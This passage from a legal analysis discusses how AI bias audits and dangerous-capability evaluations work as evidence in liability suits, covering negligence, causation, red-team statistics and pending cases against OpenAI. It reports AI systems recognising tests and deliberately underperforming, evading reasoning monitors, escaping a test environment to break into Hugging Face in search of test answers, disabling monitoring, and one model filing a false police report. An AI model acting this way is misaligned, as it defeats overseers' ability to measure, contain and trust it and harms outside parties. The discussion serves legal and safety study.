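The new rules affect fair-housing and credit claims differently. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities*, and the housing department cannot overrule that decision. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims, so lenders now have a stronger defence against them there. But judges must still interpret the Act themselves, because *Loper Bright* (2024) ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

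### State laws and Colorado's reversal

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools, among other practices. Illinois's law against AI-related discrimination in employment, which Chien and colleagues list among the new state measures, took effect in January 2026 and covers discriminatory effects as well as intent. State attorneys general can also enforce older consumer protection and lending laws, as in the Earnest case.

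Colorado went further with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and users to carry out impact assessments. Businesses objected to the cost and to the uncertainty about what would count as reasonable care. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and argued that Colorado's law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

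In May 2026, before the Act took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. It mainly requires companies to tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision, explain unfavourable results, and let people correct errors and ask for human review. Like the European right to an explanation, these measures may help someone understand their own rejection but not prove a disparity between groups.

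## What dangerous-capability evaluations can prove in a liability case

A dangerous-capability evaluation, unlike a bias audit, measures what an AI model could do or help someone else do. The developer usually runs it before releasing the model to the public. If someone later uses the model in an attack, or the model does serious harm on its own, the victims may sue for negligence or a product defect. Either side may rely on the evaluation results.

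### How an evaluation works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. The evaluation has four parts.

1. The evaluators build a task that stands in for the harm, such as breaking into a sealed network in which they have planted flaws.
2. They try to elicit the model's full ability with better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. They may also test a version without its usual refusals, since an attacker might find a way round them.
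3. They score the attempts. A program can check whether the model reached a hidden file, but an expert or another AI model has to grade open-ended answers.
4. They compare the score with a threshold. Ideally the developer has decided in advance which score would require stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

To assess biological weapons risk, evaluators may ask the model questions that only an experienced virologist could answer. They may also run an uplift trial, in which one group attempts a harmless exercise with the model and another attempts it with only the internet.

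Developers publish some results of dangerous-capability evaluations. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites OpenAI's February 2025 report that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and its June 2026 report that one model had reached that point.

In a discrimination suit, the parties can check an audit against records of real decisions. A dangerous-capability evaluation concerns a harm that may never have happened, so there may be no such records. Its score also depends heavily on how testers elicit the capability, including how they prompt the model and how many attempts they allow. If a model completes 40% of tasks with expert prompting and unlimited attempts, that does not mean it would help 40% of would-be attackers. The score is better evidence of what the model can do than of how often it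 will contribute to harm.

### Foreseeability

A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that US courts may consider foreseeability at three points. In most states, a judge considers it when deciding whether a duty existed. A jury then considers whether a reasonable developer would have anticipated the risk, and whether the injury was of the same general kind as that risk.

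An evaluation helps the plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable, because it records what the developer was worried about. A company can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen its model helping novices create biological threats if it has reported that the model can do so. Even an evaluation that found no dangerous capability shows that the developer had thought of the danger, though it may also support an argument that the risk looked small. The record matters especially if a criminal used the model, because the developer may argue, as CoreLogic did about the landlord, that someone else's decision caused the harm. That argument is weaker if the developer had tested whether the model could help with the same crime.

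A dangerous-capability evaluation is less useful when the harm is of a different kind from the one it tested for. Abungu imagines a hospital's AI agent that wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. A test of the agent's hacking skills would not show that its developer foresaw this error. In states that decide duty on the particular facts, such as New York, a judge could dismiss the claim because nobody could have predicted that scheduling error.

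Abungu proposes that judges instead ask about broad categories. Under this rule, a developer of autonomous agents would owe a duty regarding any personal injury that results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend). The jury would still consider the specific facts when deciding breach and proximate cause, so the developer could win by showing it had designed and tested the agent carefully.

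The argument for this change is that developers choose complex models that perform better but are hard to predict, when they could use simpler ones whose decisions people can follow. Abungu concludes that unpredictability they created should not excuse them from liability. But simpler models cannot do most of what autonomous agents do, so developers may have no transparent alternative. A developer that cannot predict its agent still chooses whether to release it, though, which supports a narrower version of the argument.

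Foreseeability may matter less than Abungu expects. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Each developer claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions. The parties are therefore more likely to dispute breach, where evaluations matter more.

### Breach

Juries deciding whether a defendant was careless consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

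cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a filter costs $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $2 billion attack from 1% to 0.25%. The expected saving is 0.75% of $2 billion, or $15 million a year, which is more than the filter costs, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. An evaluation can estimate how much the filter reduces an attacker's chance of success. But calculating the yearly probability of an attack also requires knowing how many people will attempt one, which an evaluation cannot estimate.

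The plaintiff's best evidence would be that a model scored above the developer's own threshold and the developer released it without the safeguards the threshold required. A plaintiff could also argue that the developer skipped or rushed its tests. The developer would answer that its thorough testing shows it took care. OpenAI, for example, has pleaded in one pending suit that its model GPT-4o "passed that testing".

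Courts have long experience with similar arguments about industry standards. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examined 107 cases and found that following a standard almost never settles a case in the defendant's favour, and that departing from one is rarely enough for the plaintiff to win. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the paper's case analysis, and some footnotes garble the citations, so the general pattern is more reliable than the account of any one case. The pattern is plausible because it matches the rule from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios. The court held that a whole industry may be careless, so a company cannot defend itself just by showing that it did what its competitors did.

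Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat system cards and reports of adversarial testing as evidence of what competent developers do. Courts give more weight to standards that reflect stable, tested engineering practice, which few AI evaluations yet do. A developer's own safety policy can count against the developer if departing from it increases the risk. But a policy alone does not normally create a legal duty. Courts usually also require that someone relied on it or that the developer's conduct made the danger worse.

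Good testing does not necessarily excuse releasing a model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model despite such a danger can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a model if an evaluation had found a severe danger that no safeguard controlled.

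### The incentive not to test

An honest evaluation can hurt the company that ran it. Ramakrishnan points out that a record of known risks helps plaintiffs prove causation and may expose the developer to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant knowingly disregarded a serious danger. Car and chemical makers have other legal reasons to test, but Ramakrishnan considers AI developers too lightly regulated to have such reasons. A developer could keep its tests privileged, as Workday did, but then could not safely rely on them in its defence.

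Strict liability would not solve this problem. Evidence of a known danger would still increase damages, and careful testing would no longer provide a defence. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that cause harm without having hired competent, independent evaluators, but doubts that any liability rule can fully remove the incentive, so the article also argues for regulation that requires developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

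Even when the records exist, plaintiffs may struggle to find an expert to explain them. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many independent evaluation groups and make up much of their staff. Some may still own shares in their old employers, and the groups depend on the companies for access to models. These ties give experts a reason to avoid testifying for plaintiffs, though they do not make the groups' findings wrong.

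Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to help plaintiffs. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Plaintiffs would then not need expert testimony on breach, and the developer would mainly use evaluations as rebuttal evidence.

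One objection is that plaintiffs who need less evidence will uncover less about how companies work. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else, and that possible punitive damages will still encourage plaintiffs to investigate. The doctrine is better suited to cases where a chatbot harms its user than to cases where a model follows an attacker's instructions. In the second kind of case, the model may have worked as its designers intended, so the plaintiff would probably still need evidence about the safeguards.

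### Whether a dangerous capability is a defect

Victims may also sue under product liability law, if the court accepts that an AI model is a product. No state's courts have clearly settled that question for software. Product liability would not cover some harms that negligence covers, such as an attack using a stolen model or a model that escaped during a company's internal use.

A flaw in every copy of a model would probably count as a design defect. Depending on the state, the plaintiff would have to show that the model was less safe than consumers expect, that its risks outweighed its benefits, or that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A high score on a capability test does not prove any of these. A model that can find security vulnerabilities is useful to the people who fix them, so the capability may be a selling point.

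Evidence about the safeguards is more relevant. An evaluator could run the same tasks on the released model and on a version with an extra filter. If the filter cut successful attacks by half and blocked little legitimate work, the plaintiff would have evidence of a better design. But the developer controls the model, as in the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

Some states restrict the evidence a developer can offer in reply. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Pennsylvania's highest court held that evidence that a product met industry standards is inadmissible in design-defect cases that weigh risks against benefits, because it "does not prove any characteristic of the product". A developer there might be unable to tell the jury that it followed the industry's testing procedure. It would have a better argument for introducing the test results, because they describe how the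 model behaves.

### Causation

An uplift trial can provide direct evidence of causation. Suppose 10% of attackers would succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it. The share of successful attacks that would not have succeeded without the model is

(success rate with the model − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the model = (25 − 10) ÷ 25 = 60%

If a model more than doubles an attack's chance of success, more than half of the successful attacks made with its help are attributable to it. That share would meet the civil standard of proof if it applied to the attack in question. The Ninth Circuit used the same doubling test for a drug's effect on birth defects in *Daubert* in 1995, on remand from the Supreme Court.

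The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker used this model for the attack.
- The attacker resembled the people in the trial. An expert might have had a 60% chance without help and gained almost nothing from the model.
- The trial task was a fair substitute for the real attack.
- The 10% figure reflects the best resource the attacker would otherwise have had. If a rival model would have raised the success rate to 20%, the share falls to (25 − 20) ÷ 25 = 20%.
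- The trial was large enough. If each group had 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 21% to 80%.

The plaintiff must also connect the harm to the developer's carelessness, not just to its model. Suppose a reasonable filter would have reduced the success rate from 25% to 15%. The model accounts for 60% of the successful attacks, but the missing filter accounts for only (25 − 15) ÷ 25 = 40%. A plaintiff who complained only about the missing filter would therefore fail to show that it more likely than not caused the harm.

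A plaintiff who claims the developer skipped a test must show what would have happened if it had run one. The test might have missed the danger, or the developer might have released the model anyway. Weil considers this a serious obstacle. Ramakrishnan thinks courts will often ease this burden, as they have for other plaintiffs with gaps in their evidence. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Under that approach, which other courts need not follow, the plaintiff with the 40% figure might still reach a jury.

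Even a precise 60% is an average over many attacks, so it would be the same for an attacker who got the crucial instructions from the model and for one who used it only to correct spelling. Usage logs can distinguish the two. If the logs show that the attacker was stuck, asked the model for help and then succeeded by following its answer, the plaintiff has much better evidence than the average. If the logs show that the model refused every relevant request, the average does not matter.

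Logs may not exist if the developer published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release models in ways that make misuse harder to trace. A negligence rule partly offsets that incentive, because a jury may find that the developer was careless to choose the riskier release.

### What a clean result shows

Developers will often rely on tests in which nothing harmful happened. If a model produces no harmful output in *n* independent trials, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

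upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a model produces no harmful outputs in 100 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate of harmful outputs is about 3%. A rate within that bound could mean anywhere from none to about 30,000 harmful outputs in a million similar uses. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the 100-trial test 99% of the time and still produce about 1,000 harmful outputs in 10 million uses. The test may help show whether a fault is common, but it is very weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

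Red-teaming means testing a system as an adversary would. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) explains that testers who can reproduce a harmful output have shown that the model is capable of it under some conditions. If the output never appears, the results can put an upper limit on how often it occurs in tests of that kind, but no number of such trials proves that the model is incapable of it.

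Kaur also asks which result is stronger evidence about how often a model produces harmful outputs. The table shows how far each result of a 520-prompt test should move the odds between a model with an unacceptable rate of harmful outputs and a safer one with half that rate.

| Unacceptable rate | No harmful output | Exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 times towards the safer model | 7 times towards the safer model |
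| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times towards the safer model | 1.8 times towards the safer model |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times towards the safer model | 1.5 times towards the unacceptable model |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards the safer model | 1.9 times towards the unacceptable model |

One failure and a test with no failures are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. One failure is stronger evidence if the unacceptable rate is lower, while a test with no failures is stronger if it is higher, because a model with that rate would probably have failed at least once. This threshold falls as the test gets larger, to about 7 in a million with 100,000 prompts.

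A lawyer could easily misuse this finding by claiming that a clean test "outweighs" a proven failure. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, the unacceptable model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and the safer model, at half that rate, between two and three. A single failure therefore also favours the safer model. Only when the unacceptable rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000 does a single failure favour the unacceptable model, but less strongly than a clean test favours the safer one. The comparison also assumes that half the unacceptable rate is acceptable, which may not be true for a harm that could kill thousands of people.

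Larger tests help up to a point. To move the odds tenfold towards safety, a developer needs 458 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, but 460,514 if it is 1 in 100,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical limit. Automation could raise that limit, but half a million variations on a few hundred questions are not half a million independent trials.

### Error rates and repeatability

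An expert who presents an evaluation in federal court must satisfy Rule 702. Hurwitz and Lu found that disputes over technical standards often became disputes over whether an expert could testify, and they expect the same with AI.

The expert should know how often the method misses a real danger. One way to find out is to test a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. The expert also needs the false-alarm rate on models that lack it. Suppose a team of skilled testers finds the capability in 90% of dangerous models and wrongly reports it in 10% of safe ones. If the team finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model is safe increase by a factor of 9. If the team's false-alarm rate were 85%, the same result would increase those odds by a factor of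 only 1.5.

The number of trials can mislead too. A tester who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, has run one campaign rather than 100 independent trials. Prompts written from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of prompts = number of prompts ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a family. With 520 prompts in families of ten and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the test provides about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

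Published reports often leave out what an opposing expert would need to check such figures. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led its Claude 2 model to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. That number would have been more relevant than the number of prompts, because users receive individual responses. In nine developers' reports, Kaur found only one measure of harmful outputs with exact counts of both failures and trials.

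Because a model's answers vary, testers need to record the model version, prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts. Without those records, an expert could not tell whether a different result came from chance or from a change in the test.

The test prompts must also resemble the uses at issue. Kaur compared two common safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That makes the benchmarks poor evidence about ordinary use. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, but researchers have no large public collection of attackers' prompts to compare them with.

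### Later model versions

A court will want evidence about the model that caused the harm, but developers update their products often. The version they evaluated before release may have lacked filters that the public version had, or the public version may have gained new tools since the test. An expert has to explain why the test result still applies to the version that caused the harm.

Hurwitz and Lu found that courts hesitate to treat a later standard as proof of what an industry knew earlier, but may accept it as evidence that a safer design was feasible. A plaintiff could similarly use a new test to show what the old model could do, but not that the developer knew it at the time. If the developer added a filter after the injury, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents the plaintiff from using that change to prove negligence or a defect. The plaintiff may still use it to show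 that the filter was feasible if the developer disputes that.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can recognise that they are being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. They might refuse harmful requests more often or perform below their real ability. Kaur cites *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025), which found that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations.

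If a model can recognise tests, this weakens clean results much more than failures. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill, whether or not it recognised the test, but one that does not break in may lack the skill or may not have used it. Suppose a model produces no harmful outputs in 100 trials, but recognises 90 of them as tests and behaves safely in those whatever it would do in real use. Only the other ten trials are informative, so the upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs rises from 3% to 26%. An expert who doesn't know how many trials the model recognised cannot calculate the right bound. Running more trials of the same kind may not help, because the model could follow the same strategy in all of them.

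Recent findings make this objection harder to dismiss. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported that the Astra model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read the reasoning it writes out before answering.

Evaluators often read a model's reasoning to check whether it has recognised a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. An expert who found no mention of a test in a model's reasoning therefore has weaker grounds than before for saying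 that the model behaved normally.

These findings do not show that any particular model hid a dangerous capability. A judge would probably not exclude every evaluation that found no dangerous capability because of them, but might reasonably ask how the expert addressed the problem. An expert could compare results from obvious tests with results from realistic ones, use extra training to draw out hidden abilities, and check the conclusions against logs of real use. If the expert did none of this, the opposing side could argue that the test measured only how the model behaves when it recognises an evaluation.

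## How evaluations are being used in suits against AI developers

Developers' own tests are in dispute in several lawsuits, most against OpenAI. No court appears to have ruled on what the tests prove. So far there are plaintiffs' allegations, OpenAI's replies and a few facts OpenAI has admitted.

### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a dangerous-capability evaluation that went wrong. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The state says about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California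 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets.

In most liability cases, an evaluation would be evidence about a harm that came later. This one caused the harm itself, so the state treats OpenAI's testing both as a source of knowledge about the danger and as the careless conduct. It sets out its argument for foreseeability in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*:

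1. OpenAI knew that its models could find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks on their own.
2. It knew that they behaved unpredictably and sometimes deceptively.
3. It removed safeguards for testing that it uses in its public products.
4. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

The state concludes that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The model's high score on a hacking test is probably the easiest point to prove, but it shows only what the model could do if it escaped, not that it was likely to escape. The earlier escapes are more important because they would show that the test environment was already failing.

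OpenAI could argue in its defense that testers have to remove safeguards, because a refusal does not show whether the model can do the task. That is a good reason to remove refusals, but removing them makes it more important to isolate the model. As KQED put it, "The models were told to hack", but nobody had told them to break into another company's servers.

The main points in the case have different standing as evidence.

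| Point | Standing |
|---|---|
| Models under test broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
| They bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet | OpenAI acknowledged it in an August report |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted it to investigators |
| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier warning signs | The state alleges it |
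| The attack was foreseeable and OpenAI broke the law | The state alleges it, and no court has ruled |

### The 80 incidents

If OpenAI did tell investigators about more than 80 incidents, the state should be able to use that statement at trial. The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside court, but it has an exception for a party's own statements when the other side offers them. The exception also covers system cards, which developers publish with their models to report safety tests, so a plaintiff can quote a system card against the developer that wrote it. The developer would usually need a witness or another exception to rely on the same results.

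The figure does not show how often OpenAI lost control or how many cases it knew about before July, because the state's opening account gives no dates for the incidents and no total number of test runs. If, for example, 60 incidents happened before the attack but OpenAI noticed only five at the time and found the rest in a later review, the five would be direct evidence that it knew its controls could fail, while the other 55 would be evidence of poor monitoring.

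Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The difference between the two counts supports the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public, especially if the company presented the shorter list as complete. It would matter less if the counts used different definitions or the undisclosed incidents were trivial.

The state also cites two reports that OpenAI published after the attack, both described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and in November it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Neither report can show what OpenAI knew in July. They are better evidence for the state's public nuisance claim, because a court asked to order changes will want to know whether the danger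 continues.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, which does not address the figure of 80. The reply may help the state, because a danger that the whole industry has identified is easier to foresee.

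### The dispute over records

The California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state says it received public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Alabama had already issued a subpoena in August about the July attack (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

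Unlike a private plaintiff, the state had the power to subpoena these records before suing, but it still sued without the full list of incidents. It can now ask for the list in discovery. Its strongest request would be for a dated log of every escape, showing when an OpenAI employee or monitoring system first detected each one.

### Two suits by nonprofits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, had sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same attack. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

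LASST relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. OpenAI therefore cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defense, but it can argue that it had no reason to expect them to escape. Its test records would be central to that argument.

Four other nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No defendant had responded by the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

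In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits open their case with incidents and executives' warnings, not test scores. They cite the Hugging Face attack and a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. They also cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

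The incidents are better evidence than Amodei's estimate or the companies' stock market filings because they actually happened. The estimate shows that Anthropic could foresee a catastrophe, but it is not based on an experiment and has no error rate, so it cannot show that a particular model is dangerous. Companies also write the risk sections of their filings defensively and include remote possibilities. To justify stopping all five companies, the nonprofits would probably need evidence about each company's models and safeguards.

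Standing may be less of an obstacle for the nonprofits than it was for the Connecticut Fair Housing Center. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet that requirement by diverting staff time to counter an unfair practice, as long as the work was not for the lawsuit. Federal courts now reject a similar argument.

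### Suits over harm to ChatGPT's users

In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, challenge the quality of OpenAI's tests. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch before a competitor. They also argue that OpenAI tested the model with single prompts, although Adam had talked to it for months. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in the single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on longer conversations.

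That drop is good evidence that the first tests did not resemble Adam's use. The later result may help show that a better test was feasible, but it cannot prove what OpenAI knew at launch. The shortened schedule is weaker evidence by itself, because it does not show that a longer evaluation would have changed the outcome.

The family also cites records of Adam's conversations, alleging that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. These flags are more direct evidence of what OpenAI could have known about Adam than any average score. OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly for mental health risks, that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use.

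Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Boone, the suits allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. In deception claims, internal tests can contradict a company's public assurances, and the states do not have to show that the tests predicted a particular person's injury.

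Florida sued in June, alleging that OpenAI "ignored internal and external safety warnings", according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In the complaint, the state Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". The office will therefore need documents or witnesses to prove what the internal warnings were. Investigators from several states have subpoenaed testing and safety-team material from OpenAI, according to Hoodline (2026).

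### What disclosure laws add

Plaintiffs will soon have more official documents. None of the new sources creates a claim for compensation, but a plaintiff with another claim, such as negligence, may be able to use the documents as evidence.

| Source | What it provides | Private suits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and confidential incident reports | Only the attorney general can seek penalties, but remedies under other laws remain |
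| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | The Act creates no private right to sue |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Reports on models and their evaluations, sent to the EU's AI Office | The code is voluntary and creates no claim for compensation |
| Commitments by six companies, December 2026 | Reviews by outside auditors | The commitments are voluntary |

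California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer promised to test each model before release and then released one untested, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, and an injured person could cite the promise as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

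The published documents will often contain too little detail to prove how dangerous a model was, because SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and lets developers redact trade secrets and security information. But developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, which gives plaintiffs something specific to request. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but that exemption does not by itself prevent discovery of a developer's own copy.

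SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report every incident. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack that only exposes data may not qualify. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer's official reports may therefore omit the near misses that would have made a later accident foreseeable.

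Companies that sign the EU code must give the AI Office far more detail than they have to publish. The revised Product Liability Directive, a separate EU law, may be more useful to injured people. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product is defective, though the company can try to rebut that presumption.

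The outside auditors could eventually provide the most independent evidence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. The value of the auditors' reports in court will depend on whether the auditors can choose their own tests and keep their working papers. If an auditor only confirms that a company followed its procedures, the report will provide little evidence of whether those procedures worked.

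### Whether developers can keep evaluations privileged

In the Workday case, the judge protected the company's bias tests because they met three conditions that most release evaluations do not.

| Basis of the Workday ruling | Typical release evaluation |
|---|---|
| Lawyers selected the test data | Engineers and outside specialists design the tasks |
| The company tested to get legal advice | The developer tests to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards |
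| The company had not sent the data to a regulator | The developer may have to give regulators a summary or the results |

If a developer's framework forbids release until a model passes a test, the developer can hardly argue that it ran the test to get legal advice. Legal privilege also depends on keeping the results confidential, but the people who build the safeguards need to see them. A developer that sends a regulator only a summary might still protect some of the underlying material its lawyers prepared, but publishing the summary would make it harder to keep the main result confidential.

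California state courts are hearing most of these suits, and they apply the state's own privilege law. Data breach cases are a closer comparison. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a breach, although the bank's lawyers had directed the work. The bank had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators, and would have needed a similar one for business reasons. But in 2015, another court let Target withhold most records of an investigation done for its lawyers, because a separate team was investigating for ordinary business purposes.

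Developers could copy Target's arrangement by running standard evaluations for release while lawyers direct a separate search for the worst failures. Plaintiffs might then never learn the results of that search. This seems a more realistic danger than a developer hiding its whole testing programme.

### When liability discourages testing

A developer can also avoid creating damaging evidence by not testing. Whether this saves money depends largely on what the developer could do about a problem it found. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that will cause $1 billion in harm. A $5 million test always finds the flaw, and fixing it costs $50 million. Victims win 40% of the time if the developer did not test, and 80% if it knew about the flaw and released the model anyway.

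| Developer's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release without testing | 10% × 40% × $1 billion = $40 million |
| Test and fix any flaw | $5 million + 10% × $50 million = $10 million |
| Test and release even if there is a flaw | $5 million + 10% × 80% × $1 billion = $85 million |

In this example, liability encourages testing because finding and fixing the flaw is the cheapest choice. That changes if the fix costs more than $350 million, perhaps because the developer would have to abandon the model. A developer that expects such a result is financially better off not testing. The incentive problem is therefore worst for the dangers that would most justify cancelling a release.

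California's suit gives developers reasons both to investigate their systems and to withhold their findings. The state is using OpenAI's candid October and November reports against it, which could make other companies more cautious about publishing. But the state is also suing over incidents that OpenAI allegedly missed or did not disclose. OpenAI learned of the July attack from the victim, so a developer cannot count on ignorance to protect it when outsiders will notice the harm.

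### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to require testing, as Ramakrishnan recommends. Developers could then no longer save money by skipping tests, and plaintiffs would know which records to ask for. But companies may do only the minimum. New York City's hiring audits show how little a required test can reveal when the rules leave important choices to the company. A rule for AI developers would have to specify the conditions of a fair test, such as serious attempts at elicitation, without fixing a list of tasks that new models would soon make obsolete.

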